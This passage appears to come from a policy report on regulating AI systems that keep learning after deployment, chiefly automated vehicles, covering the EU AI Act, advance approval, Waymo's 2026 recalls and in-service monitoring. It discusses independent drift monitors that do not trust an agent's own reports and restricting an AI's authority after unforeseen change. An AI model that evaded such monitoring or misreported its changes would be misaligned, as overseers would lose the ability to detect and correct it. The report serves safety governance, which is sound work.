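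The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. For example, the provider of software that ranks job applicants could describe monthly retraining and the limits within which accuracy must stay. If the software later began to evaluate employees for promotion, the provider would probably need a new assessment.

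This resembles the American plan for medical devices, but outside scrutiny can be weaker. The FDA has to authorise a manufacturer's plan, whereas the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. In those cases, the system might start making the foreseen changes without anyone outside the company having examined the list of them.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, most of the Act will not apply directly to cars. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle law.

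### Could advance approval cover changes nobody foresaw?

Both the FDA's plans and the AI Act's exception depend on a description of the changes. If approval covers only listed changes, a self-evolving system must either get a new approval each time it goes beyond the list or stop evolving.

A regulator could grant a broader approval by approving limits on behaviour instead of a list of changes. A rule that permits any planner behind a sound gate covers planners that nobody has thought of yet, and Wan and colleagues proved that the safety bound for such a gate does not depend on the planner. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification also leaves some room for this, because it excludes unforeseen changes that affect neither compliance nor the intended purpose. The certificate under UN Regulation 156 likewise covers the manufacturer's procedures for updates whose content nobody knows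 yet.

However, limits on behaviour protect only against the hazards their designers considered. Suppose a car learns to save energy by slowing with its electric motor, which does not switch on the brake lights. The distance gate permits this because the car never gets too close to the vehicle ahead, but drivers behind it get less warning, a hazard the gate's designers never considered. Approving a procedure has a similar weakness, because the procedure's good record comes from the kinds of change it has handled before.

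People can also respond to an unforeseen change by restricting what the system may do, rather than approving or forbidding the change outright. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses whether a system should keep the authority that people justified for it after it learns something new. It treats learning as a possible reason to change that authority, but never as a source of authority. For example, a car that has changed in an unforeseen way could lose permission to drive on motorways but still be allowed to drive slowly on roads where stopping is safe, until engineers have renewed the evidence.

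This requires a reliable way to detect the change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that software that detects drift in an AI agent run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports. Otherwise, a fault in the car could also prevent it from reporting that it had changed.

Advance approval can therefore reasonably cover unforeseen changes in how a system does an approved task, such as a planner finding a smoother way to follow another car, if an independent gate enforces limits that capture the known hazards. It is much harder to justify for a new task or a new operational design domain, such as a planner starting to use the hard shoulder, because the hazards may be new.

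### Waymo's recalls of November 2026

The United States does not approve vehicle types in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must recall them if they find a safety defect, even when the remedy is a remote software update. Waymo filed two such recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 19 November 2026. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

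One recall involved a Waymo car that followed a police officer's hand directions. Something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In this system, the regulator may formally learn of a defect only after the corrected software is on the road.

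The other recall, about closed freeway lanes, followed one in June, when Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the June correction, and Rivers reports the later events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has added precautions |
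| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing corrected software |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
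| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 19 November | Waymo files the new recall |

The June software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The software evidently did not cover every kind of closure. The filings do not show whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in May, or whether incidents per mile had fallen. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. On 30 November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

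In May, Waymo took one day to restrict the operational design domain and four weeks to start installing a correction. Restricting the domain is often the best immediate response to a fault nobody yet understands, because it removes the hazard without a diagnosis. In the autumn, eight incidents over five weeks did not lead to a nationwide halt. An up-to-date assurance case could have set a limit beforehand, such as two entries into closed lanes in a month, that would trigger a review of the claim about construction zones and the removal of the cars from freeways.

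Installing a correction does not show that it works. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that stopped for school buses but could drive on while the red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all the affected cars had already received the updated software. But in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. To close a reopened claim, engineers therefore need evidence that the corrected system works in new situations as well as in repeats of the old incidents. By the rule of three, a corrected car that passes 300 closed lanes without entering one could still enter up to one in every hundred.

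In another 2026 recall, over flooded roads, Waymo first tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter calls this an interim remedy and requires an amended report describing the final one. This keeps the safety question open after the immediate danger has passed, much as reopening a claim does in an assurance case.

### Assessment after deployment

European countries already inspect cars in service, but mainly for faults such as worn brakes and broken lights. EU law requires an ordinary car to be inspected after four years and then at least every two years. A car that received weekly updates would run about 104 versions of its software between inspections two years apart.

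CERTAIN, a research project funded by the European Commission, is developing an alternative called in-service monitoring and reporting. It would use data from real driving to assess automated vehicles throughout their lives, accounting for updates, wear, new regulations and changes in how people use the vehicles. The project based its specifications on input from groups including manufacturers and approval authorities. A report on who should govern the system and how it might fit with periodic inspections was still in preparation in April 2026. Connected Automated Driving describes this kind of assessment in general as conceptual and not yet operational.

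AutoDevSafeOps was an €11.7 million German project that ended in September 2025. Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* describes how its researchers linked a vehicle's safety requirements to contracts for individual components. Monitors checked the contracts during operation and triggered a response when a component broke one. The researchers evaluated the concepts in simulated and real vehicles, and the functions they built included an assistant for driving through construction zones.

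Waymo's recalls show that regulators need more evidence, especially about whether a correction worked, and monitoring after deployment could provide it. Monitoring protects more slowly than a gate, because a pattern usually becomes visible only after several incidents. The data must also record which software version was driving, so that the fleet's average does not hide a bad update. If a car changes its own software, even a version number may not identify the software that caused a mistake.
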